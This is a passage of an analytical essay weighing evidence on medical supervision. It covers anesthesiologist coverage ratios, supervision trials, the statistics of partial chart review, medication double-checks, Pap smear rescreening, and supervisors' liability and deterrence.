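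Still, this is better evidence on supervision than the opt-out studies, because the amount of supervision actually differed. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist on the team, says in the press release that covering four rooms is possible but should be reserved for situations where anesthesiologists think it is safe. The study can't show how the patients would have done with no anesthesiologist. Extending the trend beyond four rooms would be a mistake, because a nurse who knows that nobody is coming may plan the case differently.

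The step from three rooms to four also did more harm than the step from two to three. Clashes, in which two patients need the anesthesiologist at once, are one plausible reason. Suppose that each operation needs the anesthesiologist for a share *p* of the time, at moments unrelated to what is happening in the other rooms. For an anesthesiologist who covers *n* rooms, the chance of a clash at any given moment is

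1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second term is the chance that no room needs the anesthesiologist, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. If *p* is 10%, the chance of a clash is 1% with two rooms, 2.8% with three and 5.2% with four. Two rooms make only one pair that can clash, but three make three pairs and four make six, so clashes are about five times as common with four rooms as with two.

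Clashes are more likely than this in practice, because many operations start at the same time. If each room has a 60% chance of needing the anesthesiologist at 7:30 a.m., the chance of a clash is 36% with two rooms, 65% with three and 82% with four.

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, calculated how often clashes would occur at a large hospital in Philadelphia. They used a year of records from 24 operating rooms and marked when an anesthesiologist should be present. Most of these times were routine stages, such as putting patients under, waking them up or turning them over. About 15% were emergencies, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes.

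Anesthesiologists can help each other, so Epstein and Dexter counted a lapse only when the whole group was too small to cover every patient who needed one of them. In their illustration, Dr. Smith and Dr. Jones cover three rooms each. At 7:30, two of Smith's patients are ready to be anesthetized at the same time, and Jones is free to take one of them. At 8:35, Jones is treating a patient who is struggling to breathe and Smith is with a patient waking up in another of Jones's rooms, so a third patient has to wait.

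With one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, the hospital would have had twelve on duty, so a lapse would have occurred only when at least thirteen rooms needed one at the same time. With one for every three, it would have had eight, and nine rooms would have been enough. Epstein and Dexter counted only lapses of at least five minutes, which would have occurred on 35% of days at the one-to-two ratio and 99% at one-to-three.

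Medicare's payment rule allows an anesthesiologist to direct four cases at once but requires them to be present for the most demanding stages of each. Clashes between these stages also make it hard to do both. At this hospital, on nearly every day, anesthesiologists covering even three rooms each could not have been present for all of these stages unless some patients had waited.

Often a lapse only makes a patient wait. An anesthesiologist was needed for about 22 minutes at the start of each room's first operation, so a patient whose surgery began second might start about 22 minutes late. Scheduling can also prevent many lapses. Epstein and Dexter left out everything before 8 a.m., as if the hospital had staggered its first operations. With three rooms per anesthesiologist, the share of days with a lapse fell from 99% to 14%, though covering for staff on lunch and other breaks would raise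 it to 62%. With two rooms, the share was 0%, or 2% with break coverage.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected to the analysis in a letter headed *Flawed Model Misrepresents the Impact of Anesthesiologists to Patient Safety*. Epstein and Dexter also report that several of their colleagues saw no need for an anesthesiologist in the room when an experienced nurse puts a straightforward patient under anesthesia. If those colleagues are right, many of the lapses would be harmless. But the definition of an emergency was strict. It excluded, for example, a blood pressure of 220/140 that lasted 20 minutes in an operation scheduled for an hour, although a nurse would almost certainly call for help.

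Burns and colleagues measured average workload and did not record clashes, so the two studies are consistent but do not prove that clashes caused the extra complications. A busy anesthesiologist might also examine patients less thoroughly before surgery, or be slower to notice a problem that nobody has reported.

### Senior physicians on rounds and at night

Researchers have randomly varied the supervision of physicians in training (residents), which removes most of the doubt about whether the patients were comparable. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, ran a nine-month trial on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital, where residents work under an attending physician, a fully qualified doctor responsible for the team. Each of the 22 attending physicians spent one part of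 the trial joining the residents' morning rounds on patients already in the hospital, and another part available but absent from those rounds. The order was random.

The residents' patients had 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending joined rounds and 107.6 when the attending did not. This 15% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial, with 1,259 patients, was too small to settle whether closer supervision prevents errors. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer errors to about a tenth more. The trial's best estimate is that closer supervision prevents some errors, so it would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that it prevents none.

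The comparison group in Finn and colleagues' trial also had a good deal of supervision. According to a federal patient-safety agency's summary, the attending physician still saw new patients with the residents and met with the residents later in the day to discuss the other patients. The trial therefore tested whether it helps to have the attending in the room a few hours earlier, for patients the attending already knew about. Hearing about every patient every day is far more supervision than most NPs in the North Carolina survey reported.

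Rounds took 202 minutes on average under both arrangements, so the attending's presence did not slow the team down. But interns, who are first-year residents, spoke less when the attending was there. Only 72% of them felt autonomous, compared with 91% when the attending stayed away. For more senior residents, the figures were 58% and 97%. If residents learn by making decisions, closer supervision may lead to worse care for patients they treat years later, which a nine-month trial can't measure.

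All of the attending physicians rated the quality of care highly when they joined rounds, compared with 80% when they didn't. They may have noticed improvements that the error count missed, but people also tend to think their own presence helps. This is a reason for caution about supervisors' reports of how much supervision achieves, including those that doctors gave to the Leng review.

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested supervision in the care of much sicker patients. Over a year at a teaching hospital, an intensivist (a physician who specializes in intensive care) stayed in the hospital all night in randomly chosen weeks. In the other weeks, the staff on duty at night could phone the daytime specialists.

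According to NEJM Journal Watch, a trial of having a critical care physician in the ICU at night covered 1,598 patients, 61% of whom arrived in the unit at night. Patients spent about as long in intensive care and in the hospital with or without the nighttime physician, and deaths and readmissions did not differ. *Having a Nighttime Critical Care Physician in the ICU Doesn't Improve Patient* reports no clear benefit for patients who arrived at night or for the most critically ill. The main outcome was length of stay, and the trial may have been too small to detect a modest change in deaths.

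Observational research on intensive care is consistent with this. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no link between a unit's type of night cover and its death rate after adjusting for risk. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* covers American units that already had intensive specialist staffing by day. The odds of death were 8% higher in units that also had a specialist at night, but this result adds very little because the true odds could be anywhere from 37% lower to 84% higher.

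As on the general wards, when no specialist was in the building, one could advise on an urgent case by phone within minutes. These results suggest that a phone call can be nearly as good as having the specialist present when the people at the bedside are trained and know when to call, but they don't show that a unit could do without the specialist.

*The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* examined 15,084 operations and found no significant differences in deaths or complications between patients of supervised residents, supervised nurse anesthetists or anesthesiologist assistants, and anesthesiologists working alone. Supervision may have made up for the residents' inexperience, or the residents may have been assigned cases they could have managed alone. The result is reassuring about supervised training, but because the study had no group of unsupervised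 residents, hospitals can't tell from it how much of the safety comes from the supervisor.

### When supervision is likelier to help

These results may be mixed because supervision helps most when the supervisor is present and can act before harm occurs, and when the worker is inexperienced or the case is hard. Some parts of this explanation have stronger evidence than others.

The evidence moderately supports the idea that a supervisor needs enough time for each case. Burns and colleagues found more harm as anesthesiologists covered more rooms, and Epstein and Dexter's calculations suggest how that could happen. But being in the same room may matter less than being free to respond. Neither randomized trial found a significant benefit from having the supervisor present rather than available, although the trial on general wards could not rule out a fairly large one.

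The importance of acting before harm occurs is mostly inferred from how quickly different mistakes do damage. A patient who can't breathe under anesthesia may suffer brain damage within minutes, so the anesthesiologist has to arrive almost at once. On a general ward, an attending who learns in the afternoon that a resident chose the wrong antibiotic can often still change it. This may be why having attendings join morning rounds made no clear difference. But none of these studies compared the same check before and after a decision took effect. In all of them, supervisors were involved while the patient was still under care, so the studies offer little support for reviewing charts days later.

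The idea that beginners benefit most is also an inference. Burns and colleagues' published results don't separate new nurse anesthetists from experienced ones. Finn and colleagues studied beginners, but attending physicians still saw every new patient with them. The diagnosis is least certain at that point and a beginner probably needs the most help, so supervision stayed in place where it was most likely to matter. Closer supervision is also likely to help during procedures, because a supervisor at the bedside can stop a resident from putting a needle in the wrong place, which is usually impossible by phone, but neither randomized trial tested this.

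The best evidence here suggests that closer supervision does not help with hard cases, since the sickest patients in Kerlin and colleagues' trial did not clearly benefit from a specialist at night. One possible reason is that sickness is a poor measure of how much a patient needs another opinion. The right treatment for a patient close to death on a ventilator may be obvious to everyone on the unit, while someone with mild but puzzling symptoms may need an expert more.

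Research on surgery has similar gaps. When a senior surgeon runs two overlapping operations, residents do part of the work without the surgeon in the room. Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes*, criticize a study of 87,000 such cases for not recording the residents' experience or the difficulty of the parts they did alone. A resident about to graduate can do much of a common operation with little help. If surgeons leave the room mainly when such a resident is doing something easy, overlapping surgery will look safe on average, even if leaving a first-year resident alone with a difficult step would be dangerous.

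## How many errors can partial review catch?

A physician who reviews a random 10% of charts will see about 10% of the errors and notice only some of those. Quickly checking all the work can catch more. In cervical cancer screening, where the law regulates checking in unusual detail, a fast second look at every slide finds several times as many missed abnormalities as a careful second reading of 10% of the slides.

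### The arithmetic of chart review

The effect of a review can be written as

share of harm prevented = review coverage × detection rate × share still correctable.

Review coverage is the share of the work that the reviewer examines, and the detection rate is the share of errors in that work that the reviewer notices. The last term is the share of noticed errors that someone can still correct before they do damage.

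Suppose a physician supervises four NPs who each see 20 patients a day, 20 days a month. If 2% of those 1,600 visits contain a serious error, there are 32 errors a month. A random 10% review covers 160 charts, which contain about three errors on average. With a detection rate of 50%, the physician finds one or two of them, usually after the patient has gone home. If half of those are still correctable, the review prevents 2.5% of the harm (10% × 50% × 50%), equivalent to less than one error a month.

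In about one month in five, the physician would also find no serious errors by chance, so a practice with 32 of them would appear to have none.

A physician who reviews 160 of 1,600 charts each month would still prevent only 10% of the harm, even if she caught every error in them in time. Signing all 1,600 charts at 30 seconds each would take just over 13 hours a month, the same as spending five minutes on each of 160. That would raise coverage to 100%, but nobody knows what share of errors a physician catches in 30 seconds.

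A physician who reads 10% of the charts and catches half the errors in them finds 5% of all errors. Skimming every chart finds more if the physician notices more than one error in 20. That seems achievable for obvious prescribing errors, but perhaps not for wrong diagnoses.

### Catching errors and measuring them

Even a review that catches few errors could show how often errors occur, and the physician could then retrain a nurse practitioner or supervise them more closely. For this purpose, the number of charts reviewed matters much more than the share reviewed. A random sample of 160 charts estimates the error rate about as well in a practice with 16,000 visits as in one with 1,600, although the share of errors it catches would be only a tenth as large in the bigger practice.

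A review that finds no errors can still leave many undetected. If a share *p* of all charts contain an error, the chance that *n* random charts contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a reviewer who finds no errors in *n* charts can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 160 charts the limit is 1.9%, which still allows 30 serious errors a month in the example. If the physician notices only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 3.8%, or 60 errors. The rule is less exact for very small samples. Under the exact formula, ten error-free charts, which might be a whole quarter's review in New York, rule out only error rates above about 26%.

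Partial review also makes it hard to tell a good practice from a worse one. Suppose the physician reads 160 charts a month, notices every error in them, and investigates after finding seven or more. If the true error rate is 2%, this rule causes a false alarm in only about 4% of months. But if the rate doubles to 4%, the physician will investigate in only 46% of months. A physician who notices half of the errors could lower the threshold to five, but would then detect the doubling in only about 22% of months.

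Judging a single NP is harder still, because only 40 of the 160 charts are that NP's. The physician would need about a year of these reviews to have an 80% chance of noticing that the NP makes twice as many errors as expected.

### Random or targeted selection

A physician can catch more errors by reviewing the kinds of visits where errors are most common. Suppose that 320 of the 1,600 visits involve risky drugs or patients with several illnesses, and that half of the errors occur in those visits. If the physician picks all 160 charts for review from this group, they will contain eight errors on average, compared with about three in a random sample of all visits. States that require extra review of controlled-drug prescriptions apply the same idea.

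However, the physician no longer knows the overall error rate. Eight errors in 160 charts is 5%, well above the true 2%, and the physician sees none of the 16 errors in the other 1,280 visits.

Targeting also depends on knowing which visits are risky. An NP who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will record a simple visit for indigestion. A targeted review would probably also skip the less complex patients, and Chan and Chen found the NPs' extra preventable hospitalizations in that group. A sensible compromise is to take most charts from the high-risk group and a smaller random sample from the rest.

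### Do reviewers agree on what an error is?

The 50% detection rate in the example is an assumption. The real rate is hard to measure because experts often disagree about whether a chart contains an error.

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch hospital's review committee judged 50 records of patients who had died a second time, without seeing its verdicts from some years before. A specialist read each record and presented it to the committee, which decided whether medical care had harmed the patient. The committee found harm in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, and reached the same verdict both times on 82% of the 50 records.

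Some of that agreement is luck. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these totals would match on half of the records. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64, which is fairly good on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the committee was much less consistent about whether the harm was preventable, a question closer to whether someone made an error. It judged 17 of the 25 cases of harm potentially preventable the first time and only 11 of the 28 the second time, and κ was 0.32. When a different specialist presented the record the second time, κ was 0.03, so the two verdicts agreed about as often as they would by chance. That last figure comes from only about a dozen cases and could be far off.

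Other studies have also found low agreement between reviewers. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers at a Canadian hospital worked in pairs to judge problems that patients reported after going home. The pairs initially agreed on 52% to 75% of cases, with κ between 0.14 and 0.33. Agreement rose to over 85% after they rated the cases again, though this does not show that the consensus was right. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team that looked for harm from drugs largely agreed with its own findings a year later (κ = 0.74), but agreement between different reviewers was poor (κ = 0.24).

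A physician who reviews charts alone may be consistent and still flag different charts than a colleague would. A quota that sets only the number of charts to review does not reduce this disagreement. The disagreement also makes review less useful for comparing nurse practitioners (NPs), because an NP's apparent error rate depends partly on who reads the charts.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check certain drugs before patients get them. Unlike most chart review, this check covers every dose of those drugs and happens before any harm. If it still fails to prevent errors, the likely reason is a low detection rate.

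At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. For 3,563 of these doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check by a second nurse, in which neither nurse told the other what they expected to find. The second nurse did a complete check in 93.5% of cases, but only 1% of the checks were independent. In almost all the others, the first nurse gave the second some of the answers, for example by naming the drug.

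These checks made no clear difference to the error rate. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The count included any departure from the prescription or from hospital procedure, so many of the errors were minor. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

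The results were better when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for doses of such drugs that weren't double-checked, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for these checks, so they may have asked when they were unsure. But nurses also double-checked more when they weren't multitasking, and they may have been more careful at those moments. The optional checks were hardly ever independent either, so independence can't explain the lower error rate.

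The wider evidence on double-checking is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks if hospitals use them selectively. This position is reasonable, because hospitals have rarely carried out independent checks consistently enough to show whether they work.

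Simulations can measure the detection rate directly, because the researchers know where the errors are. In one of the three good studies, researchers randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give either a drug that required a double-check or one that didn't, and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Only 33% of the pairs who had to double-check noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of the other pairs. All of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The double-check probably helped, although the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with some drugs than others.

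In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 55% of staff noticed that a drug was the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. The typical participant completed one of the seven steps of the double-check. The staff knew they were in an exercise, so a detection rate of 50% for a physician reading routine charts may be optimistic.

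Hospital records would not reveal most of these failures. As *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out, a nurse can document a double-check that was not independent.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, even if it is just as visible. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in laboratory searches in 2005, and many researchers have since replicated it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. The comparison is typically with searches where half of the images contain a target.

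Researchers distinguish between how well a person can tell a target from everything else and how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. According to Caruso and colleagues, the rarity of targets mainly changes how much evidence people want. After a long run of images without a target, people demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

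Professionals also miss more abnormal cases when those cases are rare. Cytologists in Boston, who examine cells for signs of cancer, missed 17% of abnormal cell photographs when half of the photographs they were shown were abnormal, and 30% when only a few percent were. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a similar result from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in which readers of mammograms missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work but 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. Wolfe suggests in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

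People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile luggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This matters for chart review because "serious error" covers many different mistakes. Even if 2% of charts contain a serious error, a physician may see a particular kind only once in several years.

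Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses that people would correct if they had the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention. Either haste or drifting attention could cause a physician signing hundreds of charts in a row to miss rare errors.

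*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect in several ways, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and this also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that people missed fewer targets when researchers scattered known targets through the search. But people mostly got better at finding the kind of target the researchers had inserted, so planting wrong doses in a set of charts might not help a physician notice missed diagnoses.

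These experiments tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a chart. In some of them, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether it was correct. Physicians who review charts rarely learn what they missed, so the effect could be weaker for them. But mammogram readers don't get immediate feedback in the clinic either, and they missed far more cancers there than in the test.

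### Cervical cancer screening

A Pap test checks cells from the cervix for changes that could lead to cancer. A cytotechnologist, a trained specialist who is usually not a physician, examines the slide of cells first. If the cytotechnologist sees something abnormal, the federal regulation *Standard: Cytology* requires a supervisor, usually a pathologist, to confirm the result and sign the report. If the slide looks normal, the regulation usually lets the laboratory report it without a second review. Supervisors therefore check every possible false alarm but only a fraction of the slides on which an abnormality could have been missed.

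Laboratories must review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative. They must select cases at random but include some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer. Unlike most chart review, this review must be finished before the laboratory reports the results, so almost every error it finds can still be corrected. The number of errors it can prevent therefore depends on the share of cases reviewed and the share of errors in those cases that reviewers detect.

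The regulation also limits speed. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50.

Congress passed the law behind these rules in 1988, after newspaper reports on "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed slides through. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories had paid cytotechnologists by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Some laboratories already used the 10% review. A California company that rescreened 10% of its normal slides told the Los Angeles Times (*Pap Smears*) that a limit of 80 to 100 slides a day would be reasonable, while the state's laboratory association called fixed limits arbitrary.

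The association was partly right. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the numbers had no scientific backing, but she also considered workload limits one of the main reasons quality had improved since 1988. Later research supports some limit, because it found that cytotechnologists miss more abnormal slides as they work faster. A review by Renshaw and Elsheikh, summarized in CAP Today, concluded that the maximum for computer-assisted screening was too high for most cytotechnologists. Some states set stricter limits than the federal government. California's limit is 80 slides a day, and the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, has drafted standards with the same limit for gynecologic slides.

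The 10% review is also supposed to measure performance. Supervisors must use it to set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, up to the maximum of 100, and reconsider that limit every six months. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists have the maximum limit.

Part of the reason may be that rescreening finds so few errors. A cytotechnologist who reads 80 negative slides a day will have about 1,000 of them rescreened in six months. Combined results from several studies suggest that about four of those would be abnormal. With so few errors, a supervisor can't reliably distinguish an average cytotechnologist from one who misses twice as many.

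### Ten percent carefully or everything quickly?

British laboratories used a different method, a rapid second look at every slide that the first reader had not found abnormal. *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh screening program, reports that all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England were doing this by 1999. Wales recommended spending 60 seconds on each slide.

*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Arbyn and Schenck, 2000) combined fourteen studies of rapid review and compared them with seven sets of results from full rescreening. Full rescreening detected more errors per slide. But a laboratory that rapidly reviewed all its negative slides would find 4.7 times as many missed abnormalities as one that fully rescreened 10% of them, and 7.9 times as many high-grade abnormalities, which are the most likely to become cancer.

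Rapid review covers ten times as many slides as full rescreening, so it would find ten times as many errors if it were equally accurate. It finds about 4.7 times as many abnormalities and about 7.9 times as many high-grade ones, which means that it detects about 47% as many abnormalities per slide, and about 79% as many high-grade ones. The extra coverage more than makes up for the lower detection rate.

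Only about 9% of the slides that reviewers flagged as suspicious were abnormal. The rest were false alarms, so a laboratory would have to reexamine about eleven flagged slides for each error it found.

*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) tested three kinds of check on the same 6,135 smears in Brazil. In rapid prescreening, someone looks quickly at every smear before the main reading. The published rates imply that the main reading missed about 180 abnormal smears.

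| Check | Missed smears found | Time, relative to 10% random review |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of 10% of negatives | 7 | 1 |
| Review of negatives from high-risk patients | 32 | 2 |
| Rapid prescreening of every smear | 132 | 2 |

The random review found about 4% of the missed smears, as the formula predicts for 10% coverage and a 40% detection rate. Reviewing smears from high-risk patients took twice as long but found more than four times as many, so it found more than twice as many per hour. Rapid prescreening took no longer than the targeted review and found four times as many as it did, because most of the missed smears came from patients the laboratory had not considered high-risk.

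A quick look seems to work better before the main reading than after it. *Improvement In The Routine Screening Of Cervical Smears* (Tavares, Alves De Sousa and colleagues, 2011) compared the two on 12,208 smears. Of 244 abnormal smears that the main reading missed, a quick look beforehand caught 90% and a quick look afterwards caught 57%. A plausible explanation is that abnormal smears were rarer after the main reading, making up about 2% of those left for review compared with about 7% of all smears. The later reviewers also knew that a colleague had already passed the smears.

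The 90% is probably too high. Prescreening caught only 76% of all abnormal smears, and it should have caught a smaller share of those the main reading missed, which were presumably harder to spot. The 90% is likely inflated because the count left out abnormal smears that the main reading and both quick looks all missed. This inflates both figures, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either one.

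A quick look also cannot replace a full reading. *Rapid prescreen of cervical liquid-based cytology preparations* reports that prescreeners at an academic medical center passed as negative 50 of 712 cases in which the routine reading then found an abnormality. Prescreening works because someone else reads every slide in full.

This evidence favors skimming every chart over reading 10% of them, but errors are harder to find in a chart than on a slide. A slide contains the cells themselves, so a second reader can see what the first one missed, whereas a chart contains only what the NP recorded. Smear reviewers also look for one well-defined thing, while a physician has to watch for every kind of medical error. A 30-second look at a chart will therefore catch a smaller share of errors than a 60-second look at a slide, and it may not catch even the one in 20 that would make skimming worthwhile.

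A clinic could measure how many errors its physician notices by planting charts with known errors among the real ones. At least two Welsh laboratories did this with abnormal slides in the 1990s to test whether their rapid review worked.

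## What does a supervision requirement achieve besides catching errors?

Reviewing a tenth of the charts prevents few errors, but a supervision requirement could still help patients through liability, deterrence and advice. If the physician does no supervising, only liability clearly remains, but the requirement costs just as much.

### How a supervisor becomes liable

A patient injured by a nurse practitioner's (NP's) mistake can sue the NP and often the supervising physician as well. *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael, Safriet and Buerhaus, 2018) attributes this to vicarious liability, under which people answer for the mistakes of anyone whose work they have the right to control, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. The rule usually applies to employers, but courts define employment broadly for this purpose.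 A law requiring a physician to supervise an NP helps the patient show that the physician had the right to control the NP's work.

A claim of negligent supervision requires the physician to have done something wrong, such as choosing an incompetent practitioner or failing to check on one. Signing charts without reading them can be the failure that proves this claim, and it doesn't protect the physician from vicarious liability.

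McMichael and colleagues also estimated how much supervision laws increase the number of malpractice payouts by physicians, using data from 1999 to 2012. In states that required full supervision and had none of three common limits on lawsuits, there were about 13 payouts a year per 1,000 physicians. Letting nurse practitioners practice independently reduced this by an estimated 31%, to about 9.

NPs' mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference. There were roughly six physicians for every NP in those years, so a difference of four payouts per 1,000 physicians would be about 24 per 1,000 NPs, more than twice the rate at which physicians paid for their own mistakes. The data are also compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a halving, and in states with all three limits on lawsuits, McMichael and colleagues found no reduction. Markowitz and Smith also found that payouts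 against physicians fell after NPs gained independence, so supervision laws probably do shift some liability to physicians, but the true effect is probably well below 31%.

### The physician who never read the charts

In *Collip v. Ratts* (Baker, 2015), the Indiana Court of Appeals considered a physician who had supervised very little. John Collip had a collaborative agreement with Dena Barger, a nurse practitioner who owned her own clinic and paid him for his oversight. The agreement required him to review at least 5% of her charts every week, but he never did. He also had agreements with eleven or twelve other nurse practitioners and worked ninety hours a week as a family physician.

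Collip did read a few of Barger's notes, and they made him worry about how many narcotics she was prescribing. He suggested a seminar on the subject but didn't follow up. In early 2009, Barger prescribed two opioids, the sedative Xanax and other drugs to Robert Ratts, who had a history of suicide attempts and drug abuse. Ratts died that March, partly from the combination of drugs. Collip had never met him or seen his records.

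When Ratts's mother sued, Collip argued that he owed no duty to someone he had never treated. The court held that a physician who signs such an agreement owes the NP's patients reasonable care in carrying it out. Otherwise, physicians would have an incentive not to review charts, because they could escape responsibility by saying they never saw them. The court did not decide whether Collip had been negligent or whether any negligence had caused the death.

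Two years earlier, in *Harper v. Hippensteel* (2013), an Indiana physician who had taken no part in a patient's care won a similar case. But the court decided that case on whether the collaborative agreement made him the patient's doctor, and Ratts's mother made no such claim about Collip.

The court added that a physician who reads the agreed share of charts and sees nothing troubling has not breached this duty, even if the NP later harms a patient. A 5% review can therefore protect the physician much better than it protects any one patient. If Ratts had made six visits, a random 5% review would have had about a one-in-four chance of including at least one. It could still have helped him indirectly, because heavy narcotics prescribing shows up across many charts. Collip had noticed the pattern but did too little about it.

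In *What Happens When an ED Chart Shows PA 'Went Rogue?'* (2017), lawyers who defend emergency physicians describe mixed results for physicians when a PA's care is challenged. One physician lost a $500,000 verdict despite having very limited involvement in the PA's work and no obligation to see the patient or co-sign the chart. After another PA missed a bleed around the brain, the patient's lawyers didn't sue the physician, who had only signed the chart hours later. A third physician got out of a lawsuit because the records showed that the PA had asked for advice but left out important facts. These are only a few anecdotes, but they suggest that a signature doesn't reliably create or prevent liability.

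### Blame without control

Supervisors can also take the blame for harm they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had limited control over what the system did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human protects the system.

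This argument doesn't fit Collip, who could have stopped Barger from prescribing by ending their agreement. It fits an emergency physician much better if the employer decides how many PAs work each shift and the physician has no time to see the PAs' patients. If that physician takes the blame for a PA's mistake, the employer has less reason to hire more staff.

One argument for requiring supervision is that an injured patient needs someone to sue. A named physician is easy to find and usually has insurance, and the patient doesn't have to work out which part of a large organization failed. This is a good reason to make someone answerable, particularly for the output of a machine, which nobody can sue. It is a weaker reason to make a nurse practitioner's supervisor answerable, because patients can sue the nurse practitioner directly. Where an employer controls staffing, making the employer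 pay would compensate the patient just as well and give the employer a reason to reduce the risk.

### Does the threat of review make people careful?

Economists usually describe deterrence with a simple condition. Suppose that carelessness brings a gain *g*, that someone detects it with probability *q*, and that the penalty is *F*. A purely self-interested person will be careful only if

*q* × *F* > *g*.

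Suppose an NP could save ten minutes by skipping part of an examination. If the physician reviews a random 10% of cases and detects half of the skipped steps in them, the NP has a 5% chance of getting caught each time. To deter the NP, the penalty has to be worse than losing 20 times the minutes saved, or a little over three hours. An embarrassing conversation with the physician might be enough. An NP who skips the same step 50 times in a month also has a 92% chance of getting caught at least once, so a fairly light review could deter a bad habit.

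None of this works if the physician doesn't read the charts, because a penalty can't deter someone who is certain they won't get caught. A new NP may believe that the physician reads them, but will probably begin to doubt it after a year without comments. Even a physician who reads the charts may miss a skipped examination if the NP records a normal result. And fear of review can't prevent mistakes that NPs don't know they are making, which probably include most missed diagnoses.

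Benjamin Olken tested deterrence in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would definitely come. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost, and compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. About 28% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected one.

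Audits can therefore reduce dishonesty, although much of the money still disappeared in this case. The villages that Olken randomly chose to audit knew the audit was coming, so the experiment doesn't show how well a random check of 5% or 10% would work. The villages with a 4% chance of an audit are the closer match to a chart-review quota, and they lost more than a quarter of the money. But a village builds a road only occasionally, while an NP writes thousands of charts a year and has many more chances to get caught.

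Supervision under a collaborative agreement also lacks much of what made Olken's audits a credible threat. The auditors worked for a central government agency and did not depend on the villages for pay. An NP who owns a clinic may be paying the physician who reviews the charts, and a physician who objects too strongly could lose the fee. The villages also knew that auditors would present their findings at a public meeting and that officials could face prosecution. Chart-review quotas typically specify how many charts the physician must read but set no consequences for an NP whose charts are poor.

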